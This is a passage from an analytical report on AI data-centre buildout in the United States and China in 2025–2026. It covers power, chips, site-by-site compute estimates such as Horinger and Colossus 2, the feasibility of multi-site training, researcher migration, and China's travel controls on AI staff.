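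Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by late 2025 a new customer could expect to wait years for one. A company that needs power sooner can buy many smaller turbines instead. In September 2025 Abilene had five in place and five more under construction. Smaller turbines generally burn more fuel for the same electricity, however, and they need air permits that neighbours can contest.

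### Chips, memory and packaging

Companies that have secured electricity still need chips. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, one gigawatt of IT power runs about 485,000 Blackwell chips. Each chip has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a one-gigawatt site uses nearly 4 million. The 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought before the US restricted memory sales would be enough for little more than three such sites.

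American companies can buy this memory freely, but they compete for the output of the same three main suppliers. A factory then mounts the memory and the logic dies side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this packaging for Nvidia in Taiwan. A shortage of either memory or packaging limits the supply of finished chips even when there are plenty of logic dies.

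Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) found in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction and hoped to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than nine gigawatts. If the 13 gigawatts are IT power, SpaceX would need over 6 million chips at Abilene's number of chips per gigawatt, more than the 5.9 million that Nvidia was expected to make for all its customers in 2026. Newer chips each draw more power, so the true number would be lower, and Nvidia should make more chips in 2027. Even so, SpaceX would have to outbid Microsoft, Meta and others for a very large share of them, which could be harder than finishing the buildings.

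### Neighbours

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that they sided against data centres in all but one. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and several other towns banned all data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over electricity bills and pollution.

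A Gallup poll in March 2026 found that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The Pew Research Center found that the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

Local opposition seems likelier to delay projects and raise their costs than to set a firm limit on national capacity, unless states begin to pass bans of their own. A limit of 25 megawatts rules out anything like Abilene, where a single building needs almost six times as much. But the votes bind only the places that held them, and some of the measures in Illinois were advisory. Ohio matters more than most states because it has seven of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, including Prometheus. In a poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary state ban. Elsewhere, a developer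 can try the next county, as long as it has land near a gas pipeline or a high-capacity power line.

SpaceX has proposed a data centre campus of up to 6 gigawatts, called Colossus 3, in Cochise County, Arizona. The county planned to vote on 9 December 2026, but the state's attorney general asked it to wait. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, and that gas turbines may supply the site until the grid can.

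### Federal land

The federal government can offer developers land where town councils have less say. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Energy and Defense departments to find sites to lease for AI data centres. In July President Trump replaced that order with one that was meant to speed up permits and still called for using federal land. The Energy Department chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

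Oak Ridge enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, and Savannah River made plutonium for nuclear weapons. These sites have guards, spare land and strong power connections, so they resemble the secure location Aschenbrenner imagined for a government AI project. But private developers would lease the land, pay for the buildings and keep control of the computing. None of the five largest American sites in late 2026 is on land from this programme, and the TVA's connection to Colossus 2 has probably done more for frontier AI so far.

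### Rivals and their landlords

The largest data centres in the United States now have more computing power than those in any other country. Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle together have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad, is 2.8 million. Huawei's site at Horinger has about a twelfth as much computing power as Abilene.

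Control is divided in a way that the size of the sites conceals. One company may own the land and buildings, a second the chips, and a third the models that run on them. Epoch AI lists who does what at the Stargate sites:

| Stargate site | Site developer | Chip owner | Planned total power | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | On-site gas |
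| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Mostly new plants built for the site |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Grid |

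OpenAI is the intended user of all seven but owns none of the chips. Anthropic also depends on other companies. It has all of New Carlisle and Colossus 1, which together hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Both Colossus sites belong to SpaceX, which develops Grok, a competitor to Claude. Colossus 2 may be the largest site in the world, but SpaceX shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, so it is not necessarily the largest cluster for training one model.

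OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided in early 2026 to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then made an agreement with the developer, Crusoe, for 900 megawatts on the adjacent land, Epoch AI reports. Crusoe will be landlord to both companies, but their computing will be separate.

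## 2025–2026: where China's chips are being installed

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, reached that size two years later. It is one of the largest AI sites that outsiders have found in China, and probably the best documented. If China were pooling its chips as AI 2027 described, most of them should be going to a site like this.

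### Horinger, building by building

Builders cleared villages to make room for Huawei's Horinger campus, which has three zones: West, South and North. Cottier and Bye examined satellite images of all three for Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) and found nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold many AI chips. That left four finished buildings, two in the West and two in the South, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

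A finished building can still be empty, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear when a fan is turning because satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown such signs. The fourth, Building 2, had passed its completion inspection by late September, according to a local government notice. Epoch AI allows another three months for Huawei to install the servers.

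| Building | Zone | Starts work | Site's IT power by then | Site's H100-equivalents by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (forecast) | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (forecast) | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The 170 megawatts in use is consistent with the 286 megawatts of cooling because Epoch AI assumes that servers fill only about 76% of the racks. That reduces 286 megawatts to 217, and subtracting 46 for Building 2 leaves about 170. The 76% is the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, a district with many other operators, so it may not apply to Huawei's buildings. If the three working buildings were full, they would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

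Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contains the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened, which gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Their 90% interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. They estimated that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Even at the top of the interval, the share would be less than a tenth.

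Horinger also gets much less computing from its electricity than American sites do. Its 170 megawatts support 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, compared with 0.8 at Abilene, based on Epoch AI's figures. Huawei therefore needs about 2.6 times as much power for the same computing. *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite* (Mainenti, 2026) cites a similar ratio of 2.5 from SemiAnalysis. Each chip at Horinger draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, compared with 2.06 at Abilene, but a 910C does only 30% as much work as one of Abilene's Nvidia chips.

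This ratio is more reliable than the estimate of Horinger's size. If Epoch AI has misjudged the cooling, its power and chip figures will be wrong by the same proportion, and the ratio won't change. The ratio does depend on how much power Epoch assumes a 910C server draws.

### Ulanqab, Wuhu and the other large sites

Ulanqab, a city east of Horinger, is trying to become China's "capital of tokens", the fragments of text that language models process and generate. By the end of 2025 it had attracted 84 data-centre projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have computing facilities there.

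Its largest known AI site belongs to VNET, a Chinese data-centre landlord. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts, making it roughly 50% larger than Horinger. The estimates for both sites are uncertain, and Cottier and Bye write only that VNET's is likely to "match or slightly exceed" Horinger. Epoch thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips, but marks this as speculative. VNET has described the campus as suited to training large language models.

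Wuhu, in Anhui province, is over 1,000 kilometres from both. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* traces Wuhu's nickname, the "Stargate of China", to an executive at a supplier for one of the projects there, and adds that Wuhu will be smaller than the American Stargate. Mainenti, citing Epoch AI's work, reports that Huawei's campus in the city should have about 151,000 H100-equivalents by December 2027. "H100e" is an abbreviation for H100-equivalents, though Mainenti's article treats it as a model of chip, and the campus will presumably use Huawei's own chips.

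A data centre's megawatts are a poor guide to its computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, near Beijing, has 169 megawatts, almost exactly as much as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, or one per 5.3 kilowatts, because it uses Nvidia's slow H20s. The comparison is a little unfair to Alibaba, since the H20 is much better at answering users than at training.

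| Site | Chip owner | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 388,000 in late 2027 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 141,000 in early 2028 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | None |

Two much larger claims deserve some scepticism. In August 2026 the green-technology company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls it the country's largest AI computing park and repeats Envision's statement that no other single AI data centre in the world can produce as many tokens. But the campus's 2 gigawatts are a planned total. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that the finished building has 120,000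 square metres of floor space, which doesn't show how many chips it holds. Both newspapers belong to the state or the Party. Cottier and Bye, who searched China's main hubs three months later, named only the VNET site and Wuhu as likely to equal Horinger.

The other claim concerns Nvidia chips in the far west. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg investigation of projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai, one of which was to have 80,500 H100s and H200s. A site of that size would equal Horinger, but the investigation found plans to install the chips, not the chips themselves. Xinjiang already had a centre with 24,000 petaflops. Tom's Hardware converts this to 12,000 H100s, which is right for 8-bit operations. If officials counted 16-bit operations, as they usually do in China, the equivalent would be about 24,000 H100s.

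### DeepSeek's gigawatt

DeepSeek plans to build its own one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, according to a Bloomberg report of 30 July 2026 that relied on unnamed sources and is cited in ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026). Reports emerged in September of an order for at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for the site, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites people familiar with the plan. As far as these reports show, DeepSeek has not confirmed either number.

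DeepSeek's order of 160,000 chips would provide about as much computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, as Horinger's 113,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Horinger's Building 6 to use the 950DT as well, and its forecast implies that each chip is worth about half an H100 and draws 1.8 kilowatts. At those rates, DeepSeek's order would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents and need about 285 megawatts, less than a third of the planned gigawatt. Using the whole gigawatt would take about 560,000 chips and provide around 275,000 H100-equivalents, which is what Colossus 1 had in July 2025.

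The 950DT does worse than the older 910C here partly because H100-equivalents measure speed on 8-bit numbers. The new chip can also work with 4-bit numbers, at twice the speed, and DeepSeek has a strong incentive to design its models around the chip's strengths. The 950DT's real disadvantage should therefore be smaller than the H100-equivalent figure suggests.

Getting the chips may be harder than putting up the buildings. The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) notes that the timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The 950DT is the version of the Ascend 950 with high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and DeepSeek's order would take two-thirds of a year's supply at that rate.

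Paying for the site is another problem. Forkast puts DeepSeek's annualised revenue at nearly $500 million. At the rate Epoch AI uses for both countries' sites, the full gigawatt would cost $38 billion, and installing 160,000 chips would cost about $11 billion. Forkast reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027, which could raise part of the money. The rest would have to come from lenders, private investors or the state. If the state paid for most of the site, it could expect some say over its use.

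### Electricity and building speed

Electricity supply does not limit the size of Chinese sites. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. American developers wait years for grid connections and compete for imported transformers, some of them Chinese, and OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap".

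ChinaTalk's estimates imply that China has chips equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, they would need 3.8 gigawatts, and running them all year would use about 0.3% of China's electricity. H20s need more power per H100-equivalent and smuggled Nvidia chips need less, but no plausible mixture would strain the national grid.

Elon Musk has predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing, partly because of its electricity supply. To match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, Huawei would need about 3.1 gigawatts and 1.9 million chips. That is a lot of power for one site, but a small fraction of the capacity China adds each year. Huawei had sold only 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, however, so Chinese chip production would have to grow enormously for Musk to be right.

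Supplying power locally can be harder than the national totals suggest. New data centres in the computing hubs must get more than 80% of their power from green sources, according to Global Neighbours' *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a reprint of a Caixin article. Wind and solar output varies, as does the power demand of large AI clusters, so grid operators have to balance both. China's grid companies plan to invest over 5 trillion yuan by 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

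Chinese companies can also build quickly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an article introducing a database that SemiAnalysis sells, reports that they routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months. Much of the equipment arrives in factory-made modules, an approach that Tencent had adopted by 2014 and American builders are only now taking up at scale. Labour is plentiful, and local protests rarely stop a project.

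China's largest AI sites have taken much longer to build. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts, while SpaceX took 15 months to reach a gigawatt at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that a Horinger building takes about two years from the start of work on its shell to full operation, and that a similar building at Wuhu took 550 days. VNET's first buildings at Ulanqab took roughly a year each, but the next group is on track to take two years.

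One reason may be a shortage of chips, as Building 4 at Horinger suggests. Its structure was complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but it did not start operating until May 2026. A contractor who can build a 100-megawatt data centre in a year does not need 15 months to install cooling towers, so Huawei may have been in no hurry to finish a building it could not yet fill. The satellite images can't confirm this, but it fits the memory shortage that limits Huawei's output.

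Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in over 1,000 facilities in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Most of the Chinese capacity was designed for many small customers using ordinary servers, so the country can have empty racks and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time. Published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of 15, so the 24-gigawatt figure is best treated as one firm's careful count.

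### The 2 trillion yuan plan

China's National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency behind the computing hubs, is drafting a programme to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) over five years on a nationwide network of AI data centres. TokenFeed's *China plans $295B AI network that politely declines Nvidia* summarises the plan from a Bloomberg report. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, with money from government bonds, state investment funds and bank loans. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the technology, including the chips.

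At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the budget would buy nearly 8 gigawatts of IT power. With chips no better than Horinger's, that would be about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 740,000 a year. Huawei's 2026 output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, so it can already make roughly enough chips for the programme, but little would be left for DeepSeek, ByteDance and other buyers. Lower building costs in China would let the budget buy more capacity, and chips would then run short sooner.

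The domestic quota mainly protects Huawei's sales in later years. If production expands as planned and Washington keeps approving Nvidia exports, state operators might otherwise prefer the American chips.

The plan would also change who controls the computing. State telephone companies already own a third of China's data-centre capacity, by Everlyn and colleagues' count, but private firms make the leading models. A network run by China Mobile and China Telecom would give officials a large nationwide stock of AI chips to allocate as they like. But the plan is a draft known from only one news report. Its 400 billion yuan a year is the same rate that a planning official predicted for the computing hubs in 2022, and actual spending on the hubs fell far short of that.

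### Can distant sites work as one?

China's planners have been trying to connect the scattered data centres that local governments rushed to build in 2023 and 2024. The state-run cloud that Chen Yili described in 2025 would assign each job to a site with spare machines. This is easier than splitting one job across several sites, because the network only has to deliver the data and return the results. It suits inference and small experiments, and OODA Loop describes the aim of Beijing's effort as meeting consumer demand.

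Splitting one training run between distant sites is much harder, but a widely repeated claim is that China has already done it. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, describes the Future Network Test Facility, which began operating on 3 December 2025. The facility spans about 2,000 kilometres, connects 40 cities through 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre, and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre.

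Whether that is plausible depends on how much data the sites must exchange. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters at two sites. Each site processes different text, calculates how every parameter should change, and sends the result to the other so that both copies of the model stay identical. At 16 bits per parameter, one exchange is 16 trillion bits. If a step takes 20 seconds of computing, the exchange can add only about 0.4 seconds before efficiency falls below 98%. That requires a connection of 40 trillion bits a second, equal to 40,000 of China's expensive one-gigabit private lines.

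The developer can get around this by sending the results while the chips work on the next batch, or by compressing them. It can also let each site train alone for, say, 500 steps between exchanges. Each exchange could then take about 200 seconds, so 80 gigabits a second would be enough, which a single fibre can carry. Distance hardly matters, because light crosses 2,000 kilometres of fibre in about 10 milliseconds.

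Two copies of a model diverge when they train separately, so the developer may need more steps to reach the same quality. Introl's headline figure of 98% could mean that the chips were busy 98% as much of the time as at a single site, or that the model learned 98% as quickly. Only the second would show that distant sites are nearly as good as one, and the result also depends on the size of the model and the number of chips. The figure alone doesn't make any of this clear, and I know of no independent test of it.

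The general idea of linking distant sites is sound, though. Microsoft has linked its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta for training. AI 2027 likewise has the leading American company train on several campuses across the country, joined by billions of dollars' worth of fibre, and assumes that these work almost as well as neighbouring buildings. But those are large sites with matching chips and one owner. A faster network would do little for China's many small centres with mismatched chips.

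A developer can also divide the work so that its sites rarely need to communicate. In AI 2027, the Chinese collective has one campus train a new model while another produces synthetic training data and a third runs experiments. If this works, a country can pool its research across separate sites. The scenario's single zone is then useful mainly for guarding secrets and surviving sabotage, and China's failure to build one is weaker evidence of whether its companies are cooperating.

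### How concentrated the chips are

In the full text of AI 2027, China sends over 80% of its new AI chips to one zone from mid-2026. Horinger held about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold, but that figure includes earlier years' sales, so the chips it added in 2026 are a fairer comparison. If Building 2 opens in December as expected, the site will have added 85,000 H100-equivalents during the year, about a tenth of Huawei's output. That is an eighth of the share in the scenario, before counting any imported chips.

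The chips look slightly less scattered when VNET's site at Ulanqab is included. If Epoch AI is right that the site uses 910Cs, it has about 160,000 of them, and the two sites together hold nearly 30% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026. The evidence supports no figure more favourable to AI 2027's scenario. However, this figure covers only one model of chip and two sites with different operators, neither of them near the Tianwan nuclear plant, where AI 2027 put its zone.

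Concentration is lower across all types of chip. Assuming Wuhu has about 100,000 H100-equivalents, China's three largest known sites hold about 300,000, or a sixth of the computing power in the country. The three largest American sites have 3.3 million, a little under a quarter of what the five biggest American owners hold. The totals come from different dates and a large Chinese site could have been missed, but there is no sign that China's chips are more concentrated by location than America's.

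ByteDance may control more chips than any single site holds. Everlyn and colleagues found that the company occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of the space it uses. This figure includes ordinary servers, so ByteDance's share of AI chips could be higher or lower. Many of its landlords publish no accounts. The two listed in the United States, GDS and VNET, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026.

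For a country trying to catch up, how its chips are divided among projects may matter more than where they are installed. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that success depends on how much computing a single project can use, and that China could catch up or even lead if it pooled its chips better than the Americans do. It estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's total computing. ByteDance has much more, but it has to use a great deal of it to serve its hundreds of millions of users, and nothing suggests that it shares the rest with DeepSeek.

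More than a third of the computing that Chinese companies can use is in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that computing rented abroad would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast was published in October, a few weeks before Washington required licences for such rentals. If the new rule works, sites such as Ulanqab and Horinger will hold a larger share of China's computing, even if Beijing never decides to centralise it.

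## 2025–2026: where AI researchers work and who may travel

Nobody keeps a census of AI researchers, so most estimates of where they work rely on the author lists of one conference, NeurIPS, which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top fifth of the field and assigns each to the country where they earned their first degree.

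The tracker's 2022 figures drew attention because they showed how much American AI depended on Chinese universities. Of the authors working at US institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% from the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. MacroPolo has since closed, but in March 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors in total. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 figures, which came from a sample of 675 authors.

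| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| Based at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Based at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Share of US-based authors with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Share of authors with a Chinese first degree who are based in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |

The number of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees at US institutions probably more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. Their share of all authors fell from 16% to about 11% (35% of 32%), but the conference accepted nearly four times as many papers, so the smaller share doesn't mean that Chinese researchers are leaving America. China has gained ground mainly by producing new researchers and keeping them.

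The Economist calculates that if the past decade's trend continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028. It also gives good reasons to be careful with that comparison. Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release open-weight models have less reason to keep their methods secret. Many of America's best researchers work for companies that publish little, so counts based on NeurIPS papers understate their number.

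The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers in Meta's new "superintelligence lab" came from China. OpenAI's list includes marketing and design staff, so the two companies may differ less than these figures suggest.

### Who stays and who goes back

Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals rather than comparing conferences. Exactly 100 of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at a US institution. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Because this group had only 100 people, the share of all such researchers who stayed could plausibly be from 79% to 92%.

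The ten who went to China were unusually influential, so losing them can matter more than losing a typical tenth of the group. Two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The Economist's sample shows a stronger movement home. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This is consistent with the 87%, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already established in America in 2019, while The Economist's figure includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries. The Economist's figure may overstate the share who return, because graduates who join secretive American laboratories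 may stop publishing and drop out of the sample.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and found career histories for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had only had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 (24%) had been at a US institution, 31 of them for just a year. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the first study, adds two papers and brings the total to 356 people. Of the 271 with known histories, 53.5% had only had Chinese affiliations, nearly the same share as before.

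About a quarter of the people named on DeepSeek's V3 paper labelled data or worked in business and compliance rather than research.

A more serious problem is that some of the career histories seem to mix up DeepSeek staff with other people of the same name. The histories come from OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of research papers. The American institutions on the study's list include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and Creative Commons. The study also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although by most accounts he made his career in Hangzhou.

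Errors of this kind mostly add false foreign connections, so the true share of staff with purely Chinese careers is probably well above half. The Economist's finding that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree supports this. The same errors make it hard to trust the update's finding that 70.3% of the internationally mobile staff ended up in China. But if most of DeepSeek's staff never studied abroad, keeping Chinese students out of American universities could not have slowed the company much.

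### Researchers and chips in different places

In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined the authors' institutions on every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and identified three main hubs: Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. Among China's leading AI companies, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai have their headquarters in Beijing, StepFun and MiniMax in Shanghai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, and Tencent and Huawei in Shenzhen. The universities that appear most often in the careers of DeepSeek's staff are Peking and Tsinghua, both in Beijing.

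The largest known AI data centres are far from where the researchers work. Ulanqab is about 300 kilometres from Beijing and 1,300 from Hangzhou, and Horinger is about 2,000 kilometres from Huawei's head office. The sites need technicians to replace failed parts, but researchers can use them remotely, so DeepSeek could make full use of its planned data centre in Ulanqab without moving any researchers there.

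American researchers live even further from their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Nvidia are headquartered within about an hour's drive. SpaceX's Colossus sites in Memphis are 2,900 kilometres from San Francisco. Frontier research is probably more concentrated by city in the United States than in China.

AI companies gathered in the San Francisco Bay Area without any official choosing it. They went there for investors, graduates of Stanford and Berkeley, and one another's employees. California also does not enforce most contracts that would stop an engineer from joining a competitor, so methods spread as people change jobs. In November 2024, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba were expanding their California offices to hire from American rivals, according to PYMNTS's *China Turns to Silicon Valley to Bolster Homegrown AI Firms*.

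### Who may leave China

For years, Chinese authorities have held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. Nusca (2026) writes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that the recent controls are new in their focus on AI and their extension to private companies. Most of what outsiders know about these controls comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and the government has published only two of the measures below.

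| Date | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Officials advise AI executives not to visit the United States | Press reports |
| Between March 2025 and early 2026 | DeepSeek staff begin handing over their passports | Press reports |
| April 2026 | Officials stop the co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Some AI staff at private companies need approval for any trip abroad | Unnamed sources |
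| 1 July 2026 | Investors may not transfer controlled technology by sending staff abroad | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Officials may stop citizens from leaving on grounds of technological security | Published regulation |
| Late September 2026 | The approval requirement extends to spouses and children | Press report |

The March 2025 advice was not binding. Officials feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The last fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* adds that Beijing also worried about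 foreign companies poaching its experts.

It is unclear when DeepSeek's staff began giving up their passports. The Next Web dates this to March, shortly after R1 came out, which would mean 2025, but in the same article it says the controls began "earlier this year", meaning 2026. It reports that staff handed their passports to the company because their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Some heard that this was company policy and others that it was government guidance. If the company holds the passports, the government doesn't need to issue an order that anyone could challenge in court.

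Beijing also acted against people whose company had already moved abroad. The founders of Manus started it in China and then moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026 Chinese officials demanded that Meta undo the deal and barred the co-founders from leaving China. That month, according to The Next Web, planners told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had clearance.

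The broadest restriction became known on 26 May. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. The requirement covers some founders, researchers and executives, but officials have not explained how they decide who is covered. The Next Web suggests, apparently based on its own estimate, that several thousand people could eventually be affected.

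### What the published rules cover

The regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026 concerns investment abroad, and some commentators have made it sound like a travel ban. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) presents it as a way to promote foreign investment and protect national security. The part that matters for researchers is Article 13, which Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates in full. Investors may not transfer technology whose export China prohibits, or transfer restricted technology without permission, by any of these means:

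- sending technical staff abroad or organising people to work there
- giving technical guidance across borders
- arranging training abroad

Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that some Chinese investors had thought these methods fell into a legal grey area. The article closes that gap and would make it harder for another company to move its team abroad as Manus did. But it applies only to people and organisations investing abroad, and only when they transfer controlled technology, so it would not cover a DeepSeek researcher attending a week-long conference in Copenhagen. Article 14 leaves the ordinary rules on who may enter or leave China to other laws.

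The border rules of 15 September apply directly to individuals. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) says they bar citizens whom officials consider a potential threat to national technology security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes the targets more narrowly, as people engaged in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security. Under that narrower version, a law-abiding researcher would be free to leave. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) uses wording closer to Reuters'.

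*China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the rules also cover people who break technology export regulations, and that analysts worry about how broad the rules are. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) names engineers, founders and specialists as the people at risk.

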